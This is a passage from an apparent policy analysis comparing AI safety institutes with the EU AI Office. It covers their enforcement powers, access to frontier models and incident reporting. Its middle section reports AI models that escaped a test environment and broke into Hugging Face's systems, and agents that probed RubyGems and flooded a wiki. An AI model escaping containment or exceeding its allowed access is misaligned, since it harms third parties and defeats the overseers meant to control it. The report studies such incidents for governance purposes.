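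Separating the institute from enforcement can leave the enforcer short of technical expertise. In South Korea, the ministry can investigate a developer, but much of the expertise needed to judge the developer's model is in a laboratory that has no power to investigate. The ministry has to borrow that expertise or build its own. The EU avoided this problem by putting both enforcement and technical expertise in the AI Office, although the office then had to recruit technical staff while preparing to enforce the law.

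Japan now faces the same decision. Its bill would create powers to demand reports and issue orders, and officials will need technical advice to use them well. The institute could provide that advice while a ministry makes all the legal decisions, as in South Korea. Or the government could let the institute examine developers' models on its behalf, which would make the institute more like the AI Office.

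## Explanations of the difference, tested against the cases

Only the EU, South Korea and some US states have binding rules for developers of advanced models, and the EU is the only one where the testing body enforces them.

Timing, the EU's limited budget, the location of the AI industry and the size of the European market could each help explain why the EU has a law. A decision to keep testers out of regulation could explain why most institutes have no powers even if a law exists.

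### A law already under way

The simplest explanation is timing. When governments started founding safety institutes, the EU already had a law in progress and needed an enforcer, while Britain and the United States wanted bodies that could start work quickly. Araujo and colleagues come close to this when they write that the AI Office, as "a product of the AI Act", is naturally tied to regulation. They make the remark in passing and say that explaining why the institutes emerged is beyond the scope of their work.

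Canada and South Korea show the limits of this explanation. Both had AI bills before their parliaments when they opened their institutes, and either could have made its institute the enforcer. Canada planned a separate commissioner instead, and South Korea left enforcement to a ministry.

A law in progress therefore creates a need for an enforcer but doesn't determine which body that will be. Timing also doesn't explain why the EU started so early.

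### A small budget and strong rule-making powers

Decades before the AI Act, *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (Majone, 1994) offered a reason for the EU's reliance on law. A government can pursue its aims by spending money or by making rules. Its budget limits what it can spend, but the companies that must comply with a rule bear most of its cost.

In 1990 the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had a budget of less than 1.3 per cent of its members' combined economic output. More than four-fifths went to farming, fisheries, regional development, social programmes and foreign aid. That left too little for large programmes in areas such as research or energy, so the Commission could increase its influence only by regulating more. The Community's founding treaty did not mention the environment, yet the Community produced almost 200 environmental laws and decisions between 1967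 and 1987. Majone (1998) called the Community an "almost pure type of regulatory state" in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*.

The Commission also attracted people with ideas for rules. Majone describes a British labour inspector who failed to persuade his own government to change its approach to machine safety. He took his ideas to Brussels and drafted the technical annex of a 1989 directive.

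Majone thought the budget was not a sufficient explanation, because it doesn't show why member states would give up power. He added that governments don't trust each other to be strict with their own companies. Regulators and companies bargain over the details, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a country is enforcing a shared rule. The Commission has more reason to be strict, because many companies would stop taking it seriously if it went easy on one. The complaints about Ireland's enforcement of the GDPR fit this argument well.

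National governments, by contrast, can raise taxes to pay for a laboratory, and they already have regulators. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes how the United States relies on bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission, much as Britain relies on its own sector regulators. A British minister worried about AI could therefore fund an institute and leave the rules to existing regulators.

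The argument about money explains the AI Office less well than it explains the EU in general. Araujo and colleagues estimate the office's set-up funding at €46.5 million, several times the US institute's budget, so the EU could have afforded a purely scientific institute. Enforcing rules on AI models also costs the EU more than writing them. In Majone's account, member states paid for most enforcement, but the Commission has to check AI models itself. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

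Habit and experience probably matter more than money. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, the legal scholar Bradford (2021) called regulation the primary tool of European integration. A single EU rule can protect consumers and remove a barrier to trade, so politicians with different aims have reason to support it. Bradford added that Europeans trust markets less than Americans do, and that the US relies more on lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

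None of this prevents a national government from passing a law. South Korea can fund laboratories and has experienced ministries, and it still chose binding rules.

### Where the developers are

Politicians may find it easier to regulate foreign companies than their own. The Next Web wrote that the AI Act "will overwhelmingly police non-European companies". If a safety requirement delays a new American model, most of the lost profit would have gone to Americans, while Europeans share in the protection. If the US Congress passed a similar law, it would be restraining companies that employ American voters and compete with China.

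The Act's history offers some support. France, Germany and Italy, which had developers to protect, opposed binding duties for models in November 2023. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) also report in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

But a government also has less control over leading developers when none are based in its jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies places that host no frontier developer and must govern models built by companies they cannot "license or tax". Its sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. Outside the EU, it finds no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. It counts risk assessment separately, which may be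 why South Korea's Article 32 doesn't change this result.

If a lack of domestic developers were enough to produce strict laws, more of these governments should have passed them, most clearly Britain's and Japan's. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and most of the other models the British institute tests are also American. British ministers' fear of putting off AI companies shows that a government may avoid strict laws to attract an industry as well as to protect one.

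Some governments with leading developers do regulate them. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed SB 53. China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and on generative AI since 2023, as Chun and colleagues record. Industry location affects who lobbies and how hard, but it is a poor predictor of which governments legislate.

### The size of the market

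A developer that moves its offices out of Europe still needs access to the EU market to reach its roughly 450 million potential customers. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) gave that name to the EU's ability to spread its rules through markets, without treaties or threats. Companies adapt to EU rules to keep their European customers, and often follow the same rules elsewhere because one standard is simpler than several.

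Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for this effect:

- The government controls access to a large market.
- It has institutions capable of making and enforcing rules.
- It is willing to make strict ones.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Capital, by contrast, can go to another country.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

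The theory explains how rules spread, and it also suggests why the EU might risk making them. European legislators can expect most developers to comply, whereas Singapore, with about six million people, has to worry that a developer will leave. Canada has more customers than Singapore but far fewer than the EU.

Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought the effect likely for parts of the AI Act, especially among large American companies. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, was also doubtful, because the risks of AI are so uncertain, the Act leaves so much open, and the Trump administration was resisting EU digital rules. He expected governments to try different approaches and borrow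 from one another.

Much depends on Bradford's last condition. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can easily treat markets differently. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, which is cheap once it has built the model. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that has signed the code would have to maintain a separate, less protected version to avoid them elsewhere.

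Even if the Brussels effect extends to AI, it may not have motivated the Act. Bradford considers the EU's influence abroad largely a by-product of rules it made for its own market. Crum quotes a 2024 Council statement that the AI Act "can set a global standard", but legislators had finished negotiating the Act by then.

Market size is also a poor predictor. The US has a huge market and capable regulators but, as Bradford observed, had been unwilling to regulate strictly since the early 1990s. Britain and Japan are among the world's largest economies, and a developer would lose a lot by leaving either, but neither has yet used that advantage to demand access to models. South Korea has a binding law, although its economy is smaller than Britain's, Japan's or Canada's.

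Market size may have more influence on how strict a law is. South Korea's fines are tiny compared with the EU's. The EU can threaten a large developer with a fine in the billions, partly because the developer would probably lose more by leaving the European market.

### Keeping testers out of enforcement

Araujo and colleagues make the fullest case for leaving an institute without powers. A body that makes binding decisions needs procedures to keep them fair and open, and those procedures take time. An institute without that responsibility can stay small and focus on the science. It can change its plans quickly when a new model appears, avoid some political fights, and perhaps learn more from developers.

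Regulatory powers could also complicate cooperation between governments. Araujo and colleagues ask how information about models would flow between a research institute and a body within a regulator. The British institute, for example, might hesitate to share a confidential test result with the AI Office if the Commission could use it in a case against the developer.

They also give reasons for combining the two jobs. Experts who work alongside enforcers could help them write technically sound rules. An institute that depends on companies for access may become too close to them, and its voluntary agreements may make politicians less interested in passing a law. But on balance, they think most institutes would do better without regulatory duties.

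It is harder to show that governments chose separation for these reasons. British ministers and the US Commerce Department couldn't have given their institutes powers without new legislation, so both may have described a legal limit as a design choice.

Canada and South Korea provide better evidence because both had bills that could have given an institute powers. Both countries clearly intended to keep regulation separate from the institute, but their reason may have been practical. Ministries already had lawyers and officials, while the South Korean institute was part of a research laboratory.

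### The predictions compared

The table tests the first four explanations by asking whether each jurisdiction should have binding rules for developers of advanced models. The answers depend on some simplifications:

- Timing gives a "yes" if a general AI law was already on its way through the legislature when the institute opened.
- Institutional means gives a "yes" only for the EU, which has strong rule-making powers but a small budget.
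- Industry location gives a "yes" if the jurisdiction has no leading developer of its own, counting Google DeepMind as American.
- Market size gives a "yes" for the EU, the US, Japan and Britain.

Deliberate separation predicts something else, that the testing body won't enforce rules, so it has its own pair of columns.

| Jurisdiction | Timing | Institutional means | Industry location | Market size | Binding rules in December 2026? | Separation: should the testing body enforce? | Does it? |
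|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US | No | No | No | Yes | No federal law; some state laws | No | No |
| UK | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No; a bill is in preparation | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | No | Yes | No | No; the bill lapsed | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

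The timing explanation fits six of the seven jurisdictions, all except Canada, and the institutional means explanation also fits six, all except South Korea. The explanations based on industry location and market size each fit three.

These scores make the better explanations look stronger than they are. Answering "no" every time would be correct in five cases. Deliberate separation also correctly predicts six, but five of those governments had no national rules for an institute to enforce. Only the EU and South Korea test this explanation, and it fits one of them.

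### Which explanations are needed

Timing is a necessary part of the explanation, but only in a modest form. The EU was the only one of the seven to finish a binding law on advanced models while it was setting up its testing body and then give that body the job of enforcing it.

The EU's institutional means are a necessary part of explaining why it was writing a law and why it chose the Commission to enforce the part on models. The Commission was used to governing through rules and had long experience of investigating large companies. The small budget probably contributed to that history, but it didn't force the EU to choose a regulator over a laboratory in 2024.

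South Korea's case also requires an explanation for keeping the institute separate from enforcement, because timing alone would suggest that the institute should share in it. The preference for using an existing ministry may be enough. In Britain and the United States, the arguments for separation probably made it easier for governments to accept an institute without powers, but without a law the institutes would have had no powers anyway.

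Industry location and market size explain only part of the difference. The presence of domestic developers helps explain resistance to regulation in Paris, Berlin and Washington, and a large market makes the EU's threats more believable. But neither factor distinguishes the EU from Japan or Britain, which also have large markets and few leading developers of their own.

Seven cases can't show how much weight each explanation deserves. The AI Office is the only testing body among them with regulatory powers, and the EU differs from the other jurisdictions in several ways. It has 27 member states, a very large market, a small budget and decades of enforcement experience. Any of these could explain why the AI Office has regulatory powers. The "yes" for institutional means, in particular, adds little information beyond which case is the EU.

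The governments also influenced one another, so their seven decisions provide less evidence than seven independent ones would. The British institute was a model for the American and Japanese ones, and British ministers reportedly delayed their bill to stay in line with the Trump administration.

Chance matters too. If Canada's bill had passed before Trudeau resigned, timing would fit all seven jurisdictions and institutional means only five. If Japan passes its bill, timing and institutional means will both fall to five, while industry location and market size will rise to four, removing most of the gap between the stronger and weaker explanations.

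Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 countries. This is some evidence against the idea that a country needs a large market to legislate. Records of what ministers and negotiators said at the time would probably reveal more about why they made their decisions than adding more countries would.

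### Who counts as a safety institute

Whether the AI Office is unique also depends on which bodies it is compared with. If CFG is right that the office isn't a safety institute, the question becomes why the EU created a regulator but no institute.

Under a broader definition of a safety institute, the AI Office might not be the only one with legal powers. China has binding AI rules and bodies that work on testing, and its regulators and their technical advisers could be counted together as one institute. Araujo and colleagues left out a Chinese "AI Safety Network" because it seemed to have little government involvement. But they also described a Chinese standards committee that tells companies, in its guidance on testing generative AI, to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and biological weapons.

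South Korea raises a similar problem, because one could count the ministry's powers as the institute's, just as the Commission's count as the AI Office's. Whether the testers themselves supervise developers affects how well enforcers understand the models, but it may not matter to a developer that receives a legal demand for documents.

The pattern holds in the larger sample. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its results, and that four in five of the public bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. In most countries, the legal powers that do exist belong to established regulators, not safety institutes.

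## What legal powers and voluntary agreements have delivered

In April 2026 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking ability. The EU's AI Office couldn't demand access until August, and Anthropic hadn't offered it any. Another five months passed before any EU body was testing a Mythos model.

### Access to Mythos

Anthropic limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The US institute also had a testing agreement with Anthropic dating from 2024.

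On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had volunteered access to its new model. By contrast, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, according to *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026). OpenAI presented its offer as a way to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves, though the offer may also have helped its business.

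Pressure on Anthropic grew that month. Thirty members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with Parliament, citing short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

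At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA to the Mythos programme, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Practical problems then held up the offer, as the two sides still had to agree on "secure access" at the European end, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

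The US export-control letter of 12 June caused a further delay. Constantin reports that it cut ENISA off, although the agency was apparently still negotiating terms. Some companies that had joined the programme early, including Cisco, kept the preview. When the US government first eased the controls, it cleared only certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). But the controls explain only part of the delay, since they lasted 18 days and ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer.

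The Next Web reported that in July the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling to obtain some advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for "structured access" as part of a plan on AI and cybersecurity.

Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention the AI Office (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

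It is unclear which configuration of Mythos 5 Anthropic gave ENISA, and a version with strong safeguards could produce very different results from one without them. ENISA also did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

ENISA got Anthropic's Mythos 5 through negotiation, and the Commission had announced no use of its power to demand access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore goes too far in calling the handover one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended. Anthropic knew that the Commission could now demand access, which may have helped the negotiation, but the Commission hasn't said whether it did.

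Voluntary access has produced more visible results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the American and British institutes had found vulnerabilities in their products, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). OpenAI said that it fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the American institute reported them. The public knows about these repairs because the companies chose to describe them, and it might never find out if a developer ignored a warning.

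### Staff and outside evaluators

Even with full access, the AI Office would have few people to run tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, and they had to cover hacking, weapons, loss of control and manipulation across several developers that release new models every few months. The British institute has a much larger technical staff and doesn't have to prepare legal cases.

On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's planned resources didn't seem to match its future tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than four times the unit's size in July, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

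Christoph compared the office with the Commission team that enforces the DSA, which had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The DSA team also has more secure funding, because the Commission can charge large platforms an annual fee for their supervision. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 contains no such fee for model developers. The AI Omnibus has added many AI systems to the models the office supervises.

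The AI Office has turned to outsiders for some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it test models for systemic risks. It can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. CFG had criticised the office in 2024 for having no chief scientist.

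Contractors can bring in skills faster than the Commission can recruit. But the office's own staff still have to decide what to test, check the work, and defend the results if a developer challenges them in court. The contractors also depend on the office to get them access to a model, which it was struggling to do in July.

The AI Office can download models with published weights without anyone's permission, so its testing of them is limited mainly by staff and computing power. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which it billed as the largest open-weight model in the world. Testing such a model properly takes specialists and a lot of hardware.

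### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

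Accounts differ on how the EU learned of this. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article on an obscure website, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public.

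Both accounts could be true. Benifei may have been speaking for Parliament, which the AI Office had no obvious duty to alert. The official may have meant that OpenAI told the Commission before making its own announcement on 21 July, which came after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office but doesn't give a date.

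It is also unclear when the American and British institutes found out. OpenAI may have told them early, since it works closely with both, but neither institute could require it to.

| Authority | What it could require of OpenAI in July 2026 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | A report on any serious incident, though the Commission couldn't yet impose a fine | Since 2 August, documents, model access and corrective measures, with possible fines |
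| US institute | Nothing | Federal guidance from October recommends notifying the government |
| California's emergency services office | A report on any "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days | No change |
| UK institute | Nothing | No change |

California's SB 53 imposes a narrower duty than it appears to. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that caused no physical injury might therefore not count.

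The attack prompted a Democrat and a Republican in the US House to propose the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train.

The EU's duty to report applied in principle, but OpenAI had room to dispute it. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out. The duty would be harder to apply to an attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

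The RubyGems case exposed another weakness, which is that the Act doesn't make clear exactly how serious an incident has to be to count as a "serious incident". OpenAI didn't formally report the case. The company said its agents had used the service for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the term narrowly.

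A third case involved a dormant German-language wiki, where OpenAI agents published roughly 18,000 posts over two months and exchanged messages with one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited Reuters, which reported that the Commission had received an incident report but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. If OpenAI did file a report, the date matters because the code of practice it signed gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents caused no measurable damage, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

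Outside researchers found the activity on both RubyGems and the wiki. A duty to report incidents is of little use if the developer doesn't notice them, and the AI Office had no way to detect this activity itself. Its advantage came afterwards, when it could demand more than the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the Commission's first requests to developers covered whether they run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The British institute could ask the same question, but OpenAI could decline to answer.

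### Whether enforcement makes companies guarded

A developer that shows the AI Office a worrying test result may be giving the Commission evidence for a fine, so the developer has good reason to involve its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. An institute without legal powers can more credibly tell a company's engineers that it just wants to understand the model. CFG made a version of this argument in 2024, predicting that a regulator would struggle to win developers' trust.

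The Mythos case offers some support. Anthropic gave the preview to the British institute, and when it later admitted an EU body, it chose ENISA, which can't fine it. But members of the European Parliament had asked for ENISA to have access, and a cybersecurity agency is well suited to testing a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic had also worked with the British institute for years, and may have trusted it more to keep a dangerous model secure.

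OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it faced the same future fines as Anthropic and still volunteered access in May. Companies evidently weigh other things too, such as their reputation and hopes of selling to European governments.

Developers aren't guaranteed to be open with an institute that lacks enforcement powers, either. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, which had no power to punish it. What developers show the American institute could still lead to export controls on their models.

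Supporters of legal powers reply that voluntary access lasts only as long as companies want it to. A developer is most likely to withdraw when it has a commercial deadline to meet or a bad result to hide, and that may be when the public most needs an independent test. A legal demand may produce cautious answers, but a developer that refuses to answer or misleads the Commission risks a fine.

American access also relies on more than goodwill. In June 2026, shortly after the government's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati described growing confusion in the industry about how much the government wanted to review models before release. A company in that position may be as guarded as one facing a regulator, and has fewer written rules on what officials can do.

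The Commission has tried to keep some of the benefits of informal contact. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* described technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's main tool, with formal powers to be used if those fail. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also told developers that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. These assurances may encourage companies to speak up early, but they don't stop the Commission from opening a case later.

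In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, industry-funded organisation that would test frontier models before deployment. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the White House was considering several proposals for such models. A separate testing body could keep engineers and enforcers apart, but relying on developers for its budget would give it a new reason to avoid upsetting them.

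### Four months of enforcement

By early December 2026, four months after its powers over model developers took effect, the Commission had sent requests for information but had announced no compulsory evaluations, orders or fines. The institutes without such powers had published more test results and helped fix more flaws, though the British and American ones had been testing models since at least 2024.

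Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. It fined X €120 million two years later, in December 2025. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Stanciuc reports it may, it will have taken about as long to open them as it did under the DSA.

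Christoph argued that the early DSA cases changed companies' behaviour well before any fine, because platforms saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. Something similar may be happening with AI. In September, after the Commission had publicly told developers to take incident reporting seriously, OpenAI announced a new internal incident-reporting framework. But journalists and researchers were also pressing the company at the time, and it had promised such a framework before the RubyGems case became public, so the Commission's statement doesn't fully explain the change.

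So far, voluntary agreements have given testers early access to leading models, and developers have fixed some of the flaws the testers found. The EU's legal powers have let officials demand better answers when a company's first ones were inadequate. The Commission hasn't yet had to show that it can obtain a model from an unwilling developer, test it competently and make the developer change it.

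### The international network

The AI Office also works with the institutes as a peer in an international network. Governments agreed in Seoul to create the network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the British institute became its coordinator.

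The new name emphasises the work members can most easily share. Even the US institute, which is instructed to oppose burdensome foreign rules, can agree with the AI Office on how to test whether a model can write working attack code.

The network's joint tests have mostly aimed to improve testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with published weights. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent answers when given a text to work from.

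The second exercise covered ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still needed to check automatic graders' work. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

These exercises help because small choices in testing can change a result. If one team gives an agent ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, they may report different success rates for the same model. Teams that record their settings and repeat each other's tests can tell whether a difference comes from the model or the method.

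Sharing information about a particular company is much harder for the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information it obtains under the Act. It may exchange such information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British and American institutes aren't regulators, so they might not qualify even with an arrangement. South Korea's science ministry, which enforces its country's AI law, would have a stronger case for qualifying than the South Korean institute.

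Agreements with developers can also restrict what an institute passes on, and a developer might cooperate less with the British institute if it expected the Commission to receive the results. The members can exchange test designs, software and general lessons more freely. Christoph thought that regulators elsewhere could also build on information from EU enforcement, if it was useful and in a form they could use.

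### How a British test could support an EU case

Testing methods developed by institutes without regulatory powers can still have legal consequences in the EU. Article 55 requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify who must develop them, so the AI Office can cite a method from the British or American institute when it argues that a developer's testing was inadequate.

Suppose the British institute publishes a way to test whether a model can break into a well-defended company network, as it did in part with Zero Energy. Other members of the network repeat the test and get consistent results. A developer then releases a model in the EU after asking it only written questions about hacking. The AI Office could ask why the developer hadn't run a more realistic test. If the answer was inadequate, the office could have its own experts run such a test, and the Commission could use the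 result to order better safeguards.

The tools are already easy to share. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. If the AI Office, its contractors and the developer all used it, they could more easily find out why their results differed. NIST's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon could serve the same purpose, even though it isn't binding in the US.

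A method that works well for research may need changes before the Commission can rely on it in a legal case. Lawyers for a developer could argue that one institute's test doesn't represent the state of the art. They could also point to Zero Energy's lack of defenders and the setup error. The AI Office would have to repeat the test under better conditions or explain why those flaws didn't affect its conclusion.

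Institutes also have reason to keep some test tasks secret, because developers may train future models on published answers, deliberately or by accident. The British institute could give the AI Office its unpublished tasks, since it owns them and they contain no developer's secrets. But a developer can see certain documents before the Commission fines it, and those might include the tasks. Even if the Commission showed some of the material only to outside lawyers and experts, it would have to reveal enough for the developer to challenge the result.
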